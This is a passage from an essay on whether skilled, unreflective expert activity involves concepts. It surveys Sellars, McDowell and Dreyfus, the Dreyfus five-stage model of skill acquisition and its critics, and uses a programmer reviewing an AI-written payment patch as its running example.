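# Whether absorbed expert coping is conceptual and open to rational assessment

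## The question and the ideas it rests on

Absorbed coping is skilled activity in which a person responds to a situation without deliberating or attending to the performance. A driver changes gear this way, and a chess master plays this way when making a move every few seconds. Philosophers disagree about whether such activity involves concepts. Hubert Dreyfus held that it does not, while John McDowell holds that concepts inform everything a rational adult perceives and does, including what the adult does without deliberating. The dispute matters in practice because experts often reach judgments in the same unreflective way, and other people have to decide what to do with those judgments.

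### A verdict without a reason

Suppose an experienced programmer is reviewing a patch (a proposed change to a program) that an AI system has written for a program that takes card payments. The patch makes the program resend any payment request that gets no answer in time. The code is tidy and passes its tests, but the programmer has looked after this program for years, and before she finishes reading the patch she feels that it is wrong. When a colleague asks why, she cannot yet say.

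Her judgment is an intuitive verdict, one reached without conscious inference. People who discuss such verdicts tend to confuse three questions. The first is what the experience was like. She may have noticed herself weighing something, or the whole patch may just have seemed wrong. The second is whether she can give reasons, either now or after an hour with the code. The third is whether anyone else can criticize the verdict with reasons, meaning considerations that bear on whether the patch is wrong.

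Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. Suppose the colleague guesses that she is worried about charging customers twice, and points out that every payment carries a unique number, so the card company discards repeats. That is a reason against her verdict, or at least against the most likely ground for it, even though she has offered no reasons and felt nothing like reasoning. How a performance feels is also a poor guide to what controls it. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of the main collection of essays on the dispute gives the example of cricket batsmen. Many believe that they keep their eye on the ball, and have a strong experience of doing so, but experiments show that they do not. A batsman can describe the experience honestly and still be wrong about how the hitting works.

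### Conceptual and nonconceptual content

The content of a belief is what the person believes, and a report of it has to respect how that person thinks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nonconceptual Mental Content* (2003) gives the example of a person who believes that her car is in the driveway. Particle physics could describe the same situation, but a report of her belief in those terms would be wrong, because she does not think of her car that way. Content is conceptual when it is of a kind that can figure in judgments and serve as a reason, whether or not the person puts it into words. Nonconceptual content guides a creature that may lack the concepts needed to state it. For example, a dog that steers round a table leg has some sense of where the leg is, but few people would say the dog has the concept of a table.

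Whether human adults have nonconceptual content as well is harder to say, and the standard test case is colour. Gareth Evans, who brought the notion into analytic philosophy in 1982, asked whether anyone really has as many colour concepts as there are shades they can tell apart. Someone may see that two very similar red chips differ but have only one concept, red, for both, so the experience seems more fine-grained than the concepts. McDowell replied that the viewer does have a concept for each chip, which they can express by pointing to it and saying "that shade".

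Critics answered that a concept has to be reusable. If a viewer cannot pick out the same shade again a minute later, they argued, "that shade" did not express a concept, and people usually cannot do this when the differences between shades are very fine. Some of McDowell's allies would loosen or drop this requirement, but it helps explain the programmer's case. At first she may be able to say only that something is wrong with the way the patch does *that*. If she could spot the same fault in another patch next week, she would have a fair claim to a concept of it, even if she had no name for it.

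Unlike the viewer of colour chips, she has the relevant concepts. She knows what a timeout and a double charge are. But having the concepts does not show that they played any part in her verdict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point about colour, that even if viewers have a concept for every shade, it does not follow that they needed those concepts to see the shades. Dreyfus and McDowell both accept that the expert has the concepts, and nearly all of their disagreement about experts is over whether those concepts are at work while she is absorbed.

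### The Myth of the Given

The main argument that perception has to be conceptual goes back to Wilfrid Sellars's *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind*, lectures that the American philosopher gave in London in 1956. Sellars was attacking the view that knowledge rests on a foundation of facts that people know without inferring them from anything and without needing to know anything else. The Myth of the Given is the belief in such a foundation.

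He started with sense data, the expanses of colour and snatches of sound that many earlier philosophers had put at the bottom. Their theories committed them to three claims:

- Anyone who senses something red thereby knows, without inference, that it is red.
- Nobody has to learn how to sense.
- People do have to learn how to know that a thing is thus and so, since this takes concepts.

These cannot all be true. If sensing red amounts to knowing that something is red, and sensing takes no learning, then that knowledge takes no learning either, which contradicts the last claim. A theorist could say that sensing is a learned ability, but then the word no longer covers itches and tickles, which were supposed to be the familiar examples of it. Saying that people classify things without learning to would conflict with the general outlook of empiricism. The remaining option, which fits the rest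 of the lectures, is to deny that sensing red amounts to knowing that something is red. A sensation of red is then something that happens to a person. Perhaps nobody could see that a tomato is red without it, but it is not itself knowledge of anything.

"The tomato is red" helps justify the belief that the tomato is ripe, because the truth of one makes the other likelier. A bare sensation of red does not present anything *as* red, so it cannot be true or false. Nothing therefore follows from it, and it makes nothing likelier. It can cause someone to believe that the tomato is red, much as a blow to the head can cause a belief, but it gives them no reason for the belief, even if the belief is correct.

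Sellars argued that an ordinary observation such as "This is green" has authority only if the report is reliable and the speaker knows that it is. The report is reliable when the speaker has a settled tendency to say "This is green" in front of green things, so that anyone who hears it can infer that something green is there. Reliability alone is not enough, because a thermometer is reliable in the same way and nobody thinks that it knows the temperature. The speaker must also recognize the report's authority, which means knowing that such reports are reliable signs of green things in standard conditions. On this view, nobody can know even one fact by observation without knowing many others.

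This threatens a regress, since the speaker presumably learned about reliability from earlier observations, which would have required still earlier knowledge. Sellars replied that the speaker only has to know *now* that those earlier things happened. A child who says "green" at the right moments need not yet know anything by saying it. Years later, the same person can remember those occasions and cite them as evidence of reliability.

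For Sellars, therefore, calling a state knowledge goes beyond describing it and places it in the logical space of reasons, the space of "justifying and being able to justify what one says". The term "space of reasons" is still used for the relations in which people support and challenge claims.

The programmer's colleagues could treat her as a good thermometer. If her unease has preceded a real bug nine times in ten, that is a sound reason to hold the patch back, and if she knows her own record, she also meets Sellars's further condition. But the record would support any of her verdicts equally, and it gives no one a way to find out what, if anything, is wrong with this patch. The colleague who brings up the unique payment numbers instead assesses this particular verdict by a reason that bears on whether it is right.

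Some critics think Dreyfus leaves no room for rational assessment. O'Connor, in *The Phenomenology of Everyday Expertise and the Emancipatory Interest*, objects that if no one can reconstruct an absorbed action in terms of reasons, the action falls outside the space of reasons, and it becomes pointless to ask whether the person acted for the wrong reasons. The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews thinks Dreyfus can allow a coarse assessment of an expert's performance and rules out only a fine-grained one that captures the sensitivities that produced it. This milder reading seems more useful for reaching verdicts. Even if no one, including the programmer, can identify the sensitivities that produced her patch, her colleagues can still argue about whether it charges people twice.

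### How McDowell gets from the Given to conceptual experience

McDowell took over Sellars's argument in *Mind and World* (1994), the written version of his 1991 lectures. He explained it again in a 1999 lecture, which Willaschek (2000) published in *Reason and Nature*. The reasoning starts from two attractive thoughts. The first is that thinking can be about the world only if it answers to experience, so that what people see and hear can count for or against what they think. The second is that experience is a natural event, the world acting on an animal's senses, and Sellars seems to have shown that merely natural events cannot count for or against anything. Together these thoughts imply that no one can think about the world. Since people plainly can, we must give up one of them.

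Donald Davidson, another American philosopher, rejected the idea that thinking must answer to experience. He held that experiences cause beliefs, but that only other beliefs can justify them. McDowell objected that this leaves thought with no rational check from outside itself. Evans held that experience can justify judgments even though its content is nonconceptual. McDowell regarded this as another version of the Given, since it treats something outside the conceptual as a source of reasons.

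His own proposal is that an event can be natural and also belong to the space of reasons. Human beings acquire a second nature when they learn a language and the practice of giving reasons, and from then on what they experience when they look at something already involves their concepts. Pietroski's (1996) *Critical Notice* of the book illustrates why this would help. Sherlock Holmes judges that a snake killed the victim because the skin has certain marks and snakebites leave such marks. He thinks the skin has the marks because he sees them. If the seeing has no conceptual content, the chain of reasons ends with something that merely causes Holmes to have a belief. If he sees *that the skin has these marks*, his experience has the same content as his judgment about the marks, and it can support that judgment as any premise would.

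Seeing is still different from judging on this view. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal even to a viewer who has measured them and judges them equal. McDowell says that concepts are involved in how the lines look, but that the viewer can decide only what to believe, not how they look. The programmer's unease might persist in the same way. She could accept her colleague's argument and approve the patch even though it still looks wrong to her.

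The weak point is the premise that only something with conceptual content can justify a belief. Richard Heck and others deny this, saying that a nonconceptual content may still be consistent with a belief or make it more probable, which could be enough to support it. Christopher Peacocke proposes more specifically that part of having the concept *square* is being ready to apply it to things that look a certain way, so the look gives a reason for the judgment without being conceptual itself. Bill Brewer, who sides with McDowell, objects that this does not explain how the person *appreciates* the look as a reason. Pietroski finds McDowell's case against his rivals less decisive than McDowell does, and that seems fair. The argument shows only that if perception justifies beliefs, and only conceptual contents can justify, then perception is conceptual. It also concerns only perception. McDowell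 had extended the claim to intentional action in passing, and Dreyfus criticized that extension as well.

### Absorbed coping and the exchange

Dreyfus drew on Martin Heidegger and Maurice Merleau-Ponty, whose work on everyday activity he spent much of his career explaining to English-speaking readers. In *Response to McDowell* (2007), he borrows an example from each. When work is going well, the hammer "withdraws" and Heidegger's carpenter does not take it *as* anything. He notices that it is too heavy for the job when the work is going badly. Merleau-Ponty's example is that when we get up to leave a room, the hand is already adjusting to the shape of the door handle. Merleau-Ponty called this motor intentionality. It is directed at something and can succeed or fail, but as Dreyfus reads it, nobody has to see the handle as a handle. According to White, in *Hubert Dreyfus*, Dreyfus made such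 coping the model case of human intelligence and agency, against a tradition that starts from deliberation and the intentions it produces.

The exchange began in 2005, when Dreyfus used his presidential address to the Pacific Division of the American Philosophical Association to accuse McDowell of falling for a "Myth of the Mental". As Zahavi explains in *Mindedness, mindlessness and first person authority*, Dreyfus meant that mind, as McDowell conceives it, plays a far smaller part in dealing with the world than McDowell thinks, not that McDowell's conception of mind was wrong. Dreyfus and McDowell then published two papers each in the journal *Inquiry* in 2007. By the last of these four papers, Dreyfus had conceded that he had misread McDowell, who never claimed that concepts must be general or that the mind works best when detached from action. *Mind, Reason, and Being-in-the-World* (2013),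 edited by Joseph Schear, opens with a new exchange between the two, followed by chapters by thirteen other philosophers.

Dreyfus published the address as *Overcoming the myth of the mental* (2006). In it he counts two different things as nonconceptual, the bodily skills that people share with animals and infants and the immediate understanding that experts have of a situation. The hand on the door handle is an example of bodily skill. The programmer's verdict, if it fits this scheme at all, is an example of expert understanding, and no animal or infant has anything like it. She could not have reached it without years of reading and writing code, much of that time spent deliberately applying rules and concepts.

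## How rules drop out as skill grows: the Dreyfus model

Hubert Dreyfus developed his account of expertise with his brother Stuart, an applied mathematician at Berkeley. Their model describes how a learner moves from deliberately applying rules to simply seeing what to do, and Hubert's later claims about experts rely heavily on it. The brothers first set it out in 1980 and revised it several times. The clearest short statement is Stuart Dreyfus's *The Five-Stage Model of Adult Skill Acquisition* (2004), which uses driving and chess as its main examples.

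### Learning to drive in five stages

A *novice* has no feel for the car, so the instructor picks out what Stuart Dreyfus calls context-free features, which anyone could recognize without being able to drive. One is the speedometer reading, which is read the same way on a hill as on the flat. The instructor gives the learner a rule based on that feature, such as changing into second gear when the needle reaches 10, and the learner follows it. This works badly, because the car stalls if the driver changes up too soon on a hill or with a heavy load.

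Even a novice driver can follow the rules of driving only by relying on abilities that nobody taught as rules. In *Revisiting the Six Stages of Skill Acquisition*, Rousse and Dreyfus (2021) point out that no instructor gives a rule for telling trucks from motorcycles, or explains that what appears in a mirror is really behind you.

With practice the learner becomes an *advanced beginner*, who notices situational aspects, such as the difference between the sound of a racing engine and that of a straining one. No list of features captures these sounds, so the learner has to hear a few good examples. The instructor can then offer the maxim of changing up when the engine sounds as if it is racing and down when it sounds as if it is straining. Someone who has never driven can follow the rule about the needle, but the maxim is useless to anyone who cannot already hear the difference. Chess players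 learn in the same way to recognize a weakened king's side, which has no precise definition, and then to attack it. The advanced beginner is still fairly detached, and can blame the instructions when they fail.

Learners eventually recognize more features and aspects than they can attend to. They become *competent* by choosing a perspective, a way of seeing the situation in which only a few elements matter. A driver leaving a freeway on a curved off-ramp, for example, attends to her speed and no longer thinks about gears. She considers the road surface and how much of a hurry she is in, and concludes that she is going too fast. She then has to decide whether to ease off the accelerator, lift her foot altogether or brake. She would like a rule for choosing a perspective, but situations differ in more ways than anyone can list. She therefore has to choose without knowing whether she is right,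 and feels relieved if she gets round the curve or shaken if she starts to skid.

Rousse and Dreyfus add that perspectives can be narrow or broad. Getting safely round this bend is a narrow perspective, which usually falls under a broader one, such as getting somewhere quickly and ignoring the scenery. A driver in a hurry notices traffic lights but forgets that the sunroof is open until it rains. The programmer's patch can also be seen from different perspectives. A reviewer who cares about tidy code has no reason to dwell on the line that resends a payment request, but that line stands out to a reviewer who thinks of the program as moving people's money.

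The *proficient* driver sees what is going on without having to choose a perspective. Approaching a bend in the rain, he intuitively feels that he is going dangerously fast, but he still uses rules and maxims to decide whether to brake or only ease off. According to Stuart Dreyfus, intuitive seeing develops before intuitive reaction because there are far fewer ways of seeing a situation than of reacting to it. The proficient driver has met enough bends to recognize the danger, but has not yet tried enough responses to know how each turns out.

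An *expert* driver's foot simply lifts off the accelerator and presses the brake by the right amount. On this account, the expert divides situations that the proficient driver would lump together as going too fast into smaller classes, each with its own response. This takes an enormous repertoire. Stuart Dreyfus cites an estimate that an expert chess player can distinguish roughly 100,000 types of position, and says that excellent players play nearly as well with only five or ten seconds a move. He and his brother once had a master add up numbers while playing at that speed. In a case closer to the programmer's, Rousse and Dreyfus describe an expert nurse who can tell from a patient's colour and eyes that his heart is about to stop, before the monitors show any obvious change.

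Stuart Dreyfus summarizes the stages in a table:

| Skill level | Components | Perspective | Decision | Commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | Context-free | None | Analytic | Detached |
| Advanced beginner | Context-free and situational | None | Analytic | Detached |
| Competent | Context-free and situational | Chosen | Analytic | Detached understanding and deciding; involved outcome |
| Proficient | Context-free and situational | Experienced | Analytic | Involved understanding; detached deciding |
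| Expert | Context-free and situational | Experienced | Intuitive | Involved |

"Components" are the elements a learner can perceive, and "commitment" is how immersed the learner is in understanding the situation, deciding what to do and living with the outcome. Rules drop out in two steps. The competent driver reasons about both what matters and what to do. The proficient driver reasons only about what to do, and the expert normally reasons about neither.

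The brothers put this more provocatively in their 1986 book *Mind over Machine*: "Competent performance is rational; proficiency is transitional; experts act arationally." The psychologist Fernand Gobet, a critic of the model, quotes the line in *Reply to Dreyfus and Rousse (2018)*. By "arational" the brothers meant acting without consciously taking a situation apart and putting it back together. The word describes how the action comes about, so a colleague could still have an excellent reason for thinking that the nurse has misread her patient.

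### Why a learner has to care

The last column of the table is the most surprising, because it shows emotional involvement growing with skill. Stuart Dreyfus considers the objection that beginners should be the emotional ones and experts cool-headed. He answers that a novice may care a great deal about learning to drive, but has no emotional stake in choosing what to do, because a rule settles it. The learner acquires that stake when she has to pick a perspective at her own risk. Elation after a good choice strengthens the chosen perspective, and remorse after a bad one inhibits it. After enough of this, she starts to see situations from a perspective without having to choose one. A learner who keeps looking for the safety of rules never gets this training, and stays at the competence stage.

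Only some emotions help the learner, and enthusiasm and the fear of looking foolish are not among them. She has to take responsibility for her choices and brood over them, replaying the game move by move. Stuart Dreyfus says that the point is to let the mistakes sink in, not to analyse them.

Stuart Dreyfus's evidence comes from Patricia Benner, who studied student nurses at each stage. She found that trainees who resisted involvement stopped developing and eventually burned out trying to keep track of all the rules and maxims of modern medicine. This is suggestive, but trainees may well withdraw because they are already struggling. The mechanism also seems to require less than he claims. Success has to strengthen a perspective and failure has to weaken it, but it is not obvious why that takes remorse rather than just close attention to outcomes. He supports his advice against analysing mistakes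 only by appealing to experience, yet chess players routinely analyse the games they lose.

### How the stages changed between versions

*A Five-Stage Model of the Mental Activities Involved in Directed Skill Acquisition* (Dreyfus and Dreyfus, 1980), funded by the US Air Force, presented the first version of the model. Its stages are novice, competence, proficiency, expertise and mastery. "Competence" there means roughly what the brothers later called the advanced beginner stage, since a competent performer recognizes aspects but has no perspective yet. Novices follow rules, and competent performers follow "guidelines", which mention aspects but treat them all as equally important. Performers use maxims only at the proficiency stage, when they can see which aspects matter for a long-term goal. By 2004 the model no longer included guidelines, and it assigned maxims to the advanced beginner.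 Anyone comparing studies that use "the Dreyfus model" therefore has to check which version each study follows.

The 1980 version also explains why there are five stages. The brothers described four mental functions, each with a primitive and a sophisticated form:

- Recollection starts with context-free features and comes to include situational aspects.
- Recognition starts with separate elements and comes to take in whole situations.
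- Decision starts as analysis and becomes intuitive.
- Awareness starts as monitoring one's own performance and becomes absorption in it.

Four functions with two forms each could combine in sixteen ways. The Dreyfus brothers got five stages by holding that the functions change one at a time, in a fixed order. The number of stages therefore depends on the claim about order, which most needs evidence.

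Absorption comes last in that order, so only masters have it. An expert in the 1980 model acts intuitively but still monitors her performance. In moments of mastery she stops paying conscious attention to it, and the mental energy she had used for monitoring goes into the performance itself. On this model, a driver can be an expert and act without deliberating, yet not be fully absorbed.

Mastery is missing from the 2004 table. In a 2008 essay the brothers used the word in nearly the opposite sense, and Rousse and Dreyfus draw on that essay when they restate mastery as the sixth stage. They treat total absorption, or "flow", as a passing state that experts and masters sometimes enter but cannot summon at will, rather than as a stage. A master, for them, is someone dissatisfied with what normally works. In practice sessions she holds back her intuitive response and deliberately tries a different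 perspective. She then has to choose the action too, as she did when she was only proficient, and may perform worse for a while. If the experiment succeeds, the new response joins her intuitive repertoire and will tend to come by itself next time.

Rousse and Dreyfus's best example is the high jumper Dick Fosbury. When deep foam mats came in, many athletes may have seen them as a minor change. Fosbury saw that a jumper no longer had to land carefully or on his feet, so he went over the bar in a way that landed him on his shoulders and back, and he won Olympic gold in 1968. The 2021 version of the model leaves more room for thinking than the 1980 and 2004 versions, since the best performers regularly interrupt their own absorption to improve it. Experts also deliberate when a situation is new to them or when they have time to question an intuition. Even so, Rousse and Dreyfus changed the table's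 "Decision" heading to "Action", which fits the view that experts normally make no decisions.

### What the model rests on

Dreyfus and Dreyfus identified the stages by analysing people's accounts of how a task had come to look different to them as they learned it, not by running experiments. They drew on a detailed description by David Sudnow, a trained ethnographer, of how he learned to improvise jazz, and on the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot's reports of how beginners and experienced players see a chess position. For flying, they used instruction manuals and interviews with pilots, who said that at the expert stage they no longer feel that they are flying an aeroplane, only that they are flying.

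The 1980 report also describes the stages of learning a second language, but the brothers adapted these from Sudnow's findings about jazz because more readers would know what learning a language is like. The language example illustrates the model without adding evidence for it. *Unveiling professional development*, Dall'Alba and Sandberg's (2006) review of stage models, says that the brothers based their model on a study of pilots, chess players, drivers and language learners, which makes the 1980 evidence sound more systematic than it was.

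The Dreyfus brothers expected critics to complain about the lack of experiments. They argued that an experimenter who strips a task of everything familiar removes what skilled people rely on, and then concludes that skill consists of combining elements by rule. They cited research on judges by Konečni and Ebbesen. In the laboratory, the judges followed published guidelines when setting bail and passing sentence, but when the researchers observed them unobtrusively in court, the same judges relied heavily on recommendations from attorneys and probation officers.

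They also cited a reasoning experiment in which twenty-four people had to say which of four envelopes they needed to turn over to check the rule that every sealed letter has a fivepenny stamp. The answer is the sealed one and the one with a fourpenny stamp. Twenty-two people got it right, but only seven of the same people did when arbitrary symbols replaced the letters and stamps.

These are good reasons to distrust artificial experiments, but they give little support to the brothers' own method. Konečni and Ebbesen learned what judges do by watching them in court rather than asking them to describe it, and the envelope puzzle is a controlled experiment. Neither result concerns how people change over years of learning. The cricket batsmen who sincerely but wrongly believe that they keep their eye on the ball show how inaccurate a performer's description can be.

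People's descriptions of their own experience are especially weak evidence that rules drop out. A driver can report that she no longer consults a rule, but not whether one still guides her without her noticing. In 1980 the Dreyfus brothers conceded that no argument of principle excludes the possibility that the brain stores situational aspects as abstract rules, and said only that there was no experimental evidence for it. Brain imaging has not settled the question either. Stuart Dreyfus cites a study in which amateurs and grandmasters showed bursts of activity in different parts of the brain while playing chess, but he accepts that it does not show what their brains were doing.

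### Whether there are distinct stages

Benner built an influential theory of nursing expertise on the Dreyfus stages. Gobet and Chassy (2008) criticize both the theory and the stages in *Towards an alternative to Benner's theory of expert intuition in nursing*. They accept that expert intuition is real and that her theory captures the progress from slow, hesitant work to fast, fluid work, but they deny that anyone has shown that this progress comes in stages. In her largest study, Benner's team sorted nurses into stages by years of experience and supervisors' judgments, and neither is a reliable measure of expertise. Gobet and Chassy add that showing that stages exist requires many measurements, which nobody had collected for nurses, and difficult mathematics such as catastrophe theory, which models sudden jumps in something that otherwise changes smoothly.

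They then pose a dilemma. If a stage is something a *person* is at, the theory is false, because people who are fluent in one part of their field are often clumsy in another, as Benner herself points out. If a stage is only a way of *behaving* on some occasion, the theory explains much less, and it makes little sense to ask how long a nurse takes to reach the expert stage.

Their own alternative has no stages. They think experts have much the same limits of attention and memory as novices and solve problems in much the same way, but have learned a vast number of patterns, or "chunks", some of which come to suggest what to do. This repertoire could grow gradually, and so could the repertoire of situations in the Dreyfus model.

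The most public exchange on the model did not address this objection. Gobet (2018) wrote that the Dreyfus brothers deny that experts search ahead or analyse. Dreyfus and Rousse (2018), in *Commentary on Fernand Gobet's (2018) "The Future of Expertise"*, replied that he had ignored a condition. The brothers had claimed that *when things are proceeding normally*, experts "don't solve problems and don't make decisions ...". Gobet answered that de Groot's chess players searched ahead even in a position that several of them found familiar. That is a fair point against the model's description of the expert stage, but the exchange does not bear on whether there are stages.

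Rousse and Dreyfus come closest to replying. They say that the stage at which someone performs is not fixed, and that an expert may drop back through the others during a single performance. That amounts to accepting that stages are ways of behaving. They keep some of the order, saying that a novice cannot simply jump to competence. But they also allow a talented learner to skip the novice stage, as some musicians do by tinkering with an instrument before anyone teaches them a rule. The remaining claim is that intuitive perspectives come only after long practice at choosing them, and intuitive actions later still. This is weaker than a theory of five stages, but still worth testing.

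Gobet and Chassy also dispute the Dreyfus brothers' claim that learners move from abstract rules to concrete cases. In physics, learners seem to move the other way, because novices approach a problem through its surface details while experts solve it with deep, abstract ideas. If that is right, some experts end up using better concepts than they started with.

Most later research has not tested the order of the stages. In *The relationship between the levels of nurses' competence and the length of their clinical experience*, Takase (2013) had 325 nurses rate their own competence and plotted the ratings against their years in practice. *Self-Perceived Clinical Competence of Nurses in Different Working Experiences* (2023) describes a survey of 431 nurses in which self-rated competence varied with experience, and most rated themselves above what their jobs required. Such ratings could reflect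 either gradual improvement or distinct stages, and they don't show whether a nurse chooses her perspective or finds that she already has one.

Research on teaching gives the model some qualitative support. *Development of teaching expertise viewed through the Dreyfus Model of Skill Acquisition* reports interviews with experienced dental educators and finds a learning curve similar to the one the brothers describe. But almost anyone looking back on a career can divide it into phases. A direct test would follow the same learners for years and check whether changes in what they notice, how they choose and how involved they feel come in the predicted order.

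*Searching for Stages of Effective Teaching in the Maldives* (2025) looks for stages more quantitatively, though not the Dreyfus ones. The researchers asked the pupils of 31 primary teachers what their teachers did in class, for example whether they explained how a new lesson related to earlier ones. They grouped the answers into six stages of teaching and compared the English results of 350 pupils at the start and end of a school year. Pupils did better with teachers at the higher stages, which suggests that stages of some kind can be useful in describing teachers. But a teacher could reach the highest stage by working through a checklist, as a beginner does on the Dreyfus model.

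The model remains popular despite these doubts. *Skill progression models in emergency medicine training* (2025), a review, found that it was the most cited theoretical framework but that it gives no concrete guidance on how closely to supervise a trainee at each stage. Dall'Alba and Sandberg make a more basic complaint, that attention to stages distracts from what the skill consists of. They describe a team of experienced engineers who were each asked which of their colleagues were the most skilful. The engineers all named the same few people. When asked what made those people so good, each engineer credited them with more of the skills that he or she relied on, and these skills differed from one engineer to the next.

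## Dreyfus: absorbed coping is not conceptual

Even if experts stop using rules as their skill grows, they might still use concepts. A driver who has forgotten the rule about the speedometer needle can still see a bend *as* too sharp for her speed. By 2007 Dreyfus had accepted that McDowell's concepts could be of this kind, tied to a particular situation. His account of how experts learn could not by itself show that they use no concepts when absorbed, so he turned to descriptions of what absorbed activity is like.

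In his 2005 address, Dreyfus compared rules to the training wheels on a bicycle, which shows why he expected to find no concepts in absorbed coping. He said that believing an expert still follows the old rules unconsciously is like believing that the training wheels are still on the bicycle but have become invisible (quoted in Masís 2019, *The Battle of Myths*). But this comparison presupposes that the rules are gone. Anyone can see that the training wheels are no longer on the bicycle, but a rule or a concept could still guide a driver who doesn't notice it.

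### Absorption and mere involvement

In the last of the 2007 papers, Dreyfus regrets not having distinguished absorption from involvement. Someone who is learning, solving a problem or taking advice from a coach is involved. She is engaged with the task but acts deliberately and keeps track of what she is doing. Dreyfus agrees with McDowell that she experiences herself as the one doing it. Full absorption is involved activity at its best. Everything becomes easier, time seems to slow down, and she stops monitoring her performance. Athletes call this being in the zone, but Dreyfus thinks it also happens to people on a walk or deep in conversation.

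Full absorption is narrower than absorbed coping as a whole. A driver who changes gear without thinking about it may still have some sense of herself as driving. Dreyfus's argument is about cases in which even that has gone. Put together from his 2007 papers and his chapter in the 2013 collection, it runs as follows:

1. In fully absorbed coping, the equipment a person is using withdraws from her awareness, and she does not take it *as* anything, even implicitly.
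2. She responds to solicitations, which exist only within the activity. They are not facts that she could think about and then act on.
3. She has no sense of an "I" who is acting, even in the background.
4. She begins to monitor what she is doing only when something goes wrong.

Therefore no concepts are at work in fully absorbed coping, and whatever content guides it is nonconceptual.

### Doorknobs and solicitations

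Dreyfus's main example of withdrawal is the hand on the doorknob. A woman leaving a room while talking to a friend turns the doorknob, and a minute later could not say whether it was brass or steel. Most people would agree that she did not consciously think "doorknob". Dreyfus makes the bolder claim that she took account of the knob without seeing it as a doorknob, even *implicitly*. He therefore disagrees with anyone who thinks that she saw it as a doorknob but paid no attention to it.

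The claim about solicitations depends on how they differ from affordances. A door affords going out to anyone with the right sort of body and skills, whether or not they want to leave. It solicits a person to open it only when she is on her way out. What an object solicits also varies with the person's task. In White's example, a chef's knife on a kitchen counter shows up as something for chopping when the cook has onions to prepare, and as something to put away when she is clearing up.

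An affordance can serve as a premise. The fact that a door leads outside, together with a wish to go outside, gives someone a reason to use the door. Dreyfus accepts that many actions have this structure. But he thinks a solicitation cannot serve as a premise, because the pull to act exists only within the activity and cannot be stated apart from it. On his view, someone absorbed in leaving does not first register that the doorknob is graspable and then decide to grasp it.

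Dreyfus (2002), in *Intelligence without representation*, uses two ideas from Merleau-Ponty to explain how past experience guides a person's hand. The *intentional arc* is the connection between body and world through which what a person has learned changes how things look to her. Someone who has dealt with many doorknobs sees a new one as calling for a certain grip, without remembering earlier doorknobs and comparing it with them. *Maximal grip* is the body's tendency to keep improving its hold on a situation. Someone in a gallery, for example, moves back from a large painting until she can take it in, without having worked out the best distance. Rouse, in *Coping with Intentionality*, quotes Dreyfus's explanation that a departure from the best position produces a "tension", and that moving closer to that position relieves it.

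Dreyfus supports the idea of the intentional arc by comparing it to simulated neural networks. Training changes the strengths of a network's connections, so that it gives suitable outputs to new inputs without retrieving any stored example. This shows that a system can learn from experience without looking anything up. But it doesn't settle whether what the system has learned is a concept, since fluent speakers don't look up the concepts they use either.

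### What Dreyfus keeps

Motor intentionality differs from a reflex, such as a knee jerk, because it is directed at an object and can fail. A hand reaching for a door is responding to that particular door, and it fails if it closes on air.

Gehrman and Schwenkler, in *Hubert Dreyfus on Practical and Embodied Intelligence*, show how far this departs from the usual philosophy of action by contrasting it with the views of John Searle, Dreyfus's colleague at Berkeley. For Searle, a movement is an intentional action only if a mental state that represents the agent's goal causes it. He thought that this state could exist without the movement. For example, if someone holds down a man's anaesthetized arm while his eyes are shut, the man may believe that he has raised it. On their reconstruction, Dreyfus replies that such odd cases are a poor guide to ordinary activity. People drum their fingers during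 a dull lecture, roll over in bed and wave their hands as they talk. These movements are organized and sensitive to the surroundings, but nobody seems to experience a representation of a goal that brings them about.

Dreyfus uses the idea of maximal grip to explain how a movement can fail without having a goal to fall short of. The woman's grip on a doorknob can be better or worse, and she feels the difference as a tension that her hand moves to relieve. Unlike a belief, her grip is never true or false, so the standards for coping differ in kind from those for judgment.

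Dreyfus also says that the woman's coping is hers, and that she takes responsibility for it, because she can break it off. In his view, an "I" always plans and starts the overall action, such as going out for a walk. Only the activity that contributes to it, such as turning the knob, goes on without an "I". A friend could therefore still ask her why she left the room and expect a reason.

This is sensible, but it fits badly with another of his comparisons. In the 2013 chapter, he likens Olympic swimmers at their best to sleepwalkers. People do not usually hold sleepwalkers responsible for where they go, largely because sleepwalkers cannot reconsider it. A swimmer can stop mid-length if she sees another swimmer in trouble. If that ability makes her swimming her own, she must be able to respond to more than the water, even when she is swimming her best.

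### The missing "I"

Dreyfus relies mainly on Jean-Paul Sartre for the claim that no "I" is present in absorbed coping. Sartre reports that when he runs after a streetcar, there is no "I". Things attract and repel him, but he himself has disappeared. Sartre admits that when he looks back, he cannot help remembering himself as the one running. But he thinks the experience also leaves a trace of how it was before he reflected on it, and that this trace contains no "I".

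Sartre's description supports less than Dreyfus infers from it. Dreyfus quotes Sartre as being plunged into a world of attractive and repellent *qualities*, but in the fuller text he is plunged into a world of *objects* that have those qualities. The runner has lost sight of himself but still sees the streetcar. Taylor Carman, another contributor to the 2013 collection, concludes that the passage doesn't threaten McDowell's view, because the runner is aware of something he could think about. A man can surely see a streetcar *as* pulling away without thinking about himself.

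Dreyfus's other literary example comes from Homer. He suggests that when Homer's heroes eat, the lines could be translated as saying that their arms shot out to the food in front of them. This movement seems to be neither a reflex nor the result of a decision to reach. The example vividly illustrates what Dreyfus means, but a poet's phrasing is weak evidence about what anyone experiences while eating.

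To explain how a person without an "I" can notice trouble, Dreyfus proposes that the brain compares the current performance with past ones and sends an alarm signal when something is going wrong. The person attends to what she is doing only after this signal. Elsewhere he compares this to a radio beacon that warns a pilot only when the plane strays off course. While the pilot is on course, he says, "there is no experience at all".

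In *Mindedness, mindlessness and first person authority*, Dan Zahavi asks whether Dreyfus can then have a phenomenology of absorbed coping, since phenomenology is supposed to describe experience. If nobody experiences absorbed coping, there is nothing for Sartre to remember, and its lack of concepts is no more remarkable than that of a pupil widening in dim light. If somebody does experience it, Zahavi argues, it is an experience *for* someone, and some minimal self-awareness remains. In a paper with Sean Kelly, Dreyfus leans towards the second option, treating the felt pull to act as something people experience. That option makes his case stronger, because his argument depends on people being able to report what absorption was like. But then he has to explain who feels the pull. In 2007 he said only that experience can have a point of view without a subject, since the body can supply the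 point of view.

### Thinkable objects

Joseph Schear, in his chapter of *Mind, Reason, and Being-in-the-World*, identifies what may be the most important part of the case against McDowell. He points out that reasoning needs definite objects. Someone who judges that spring has begun is thinking about spring. Someone who intentionally walks across the street has a definite action in mind. She can return to it later, ask whether it was a good idea and give a reason for it, such as that the bus stop is on the other side.

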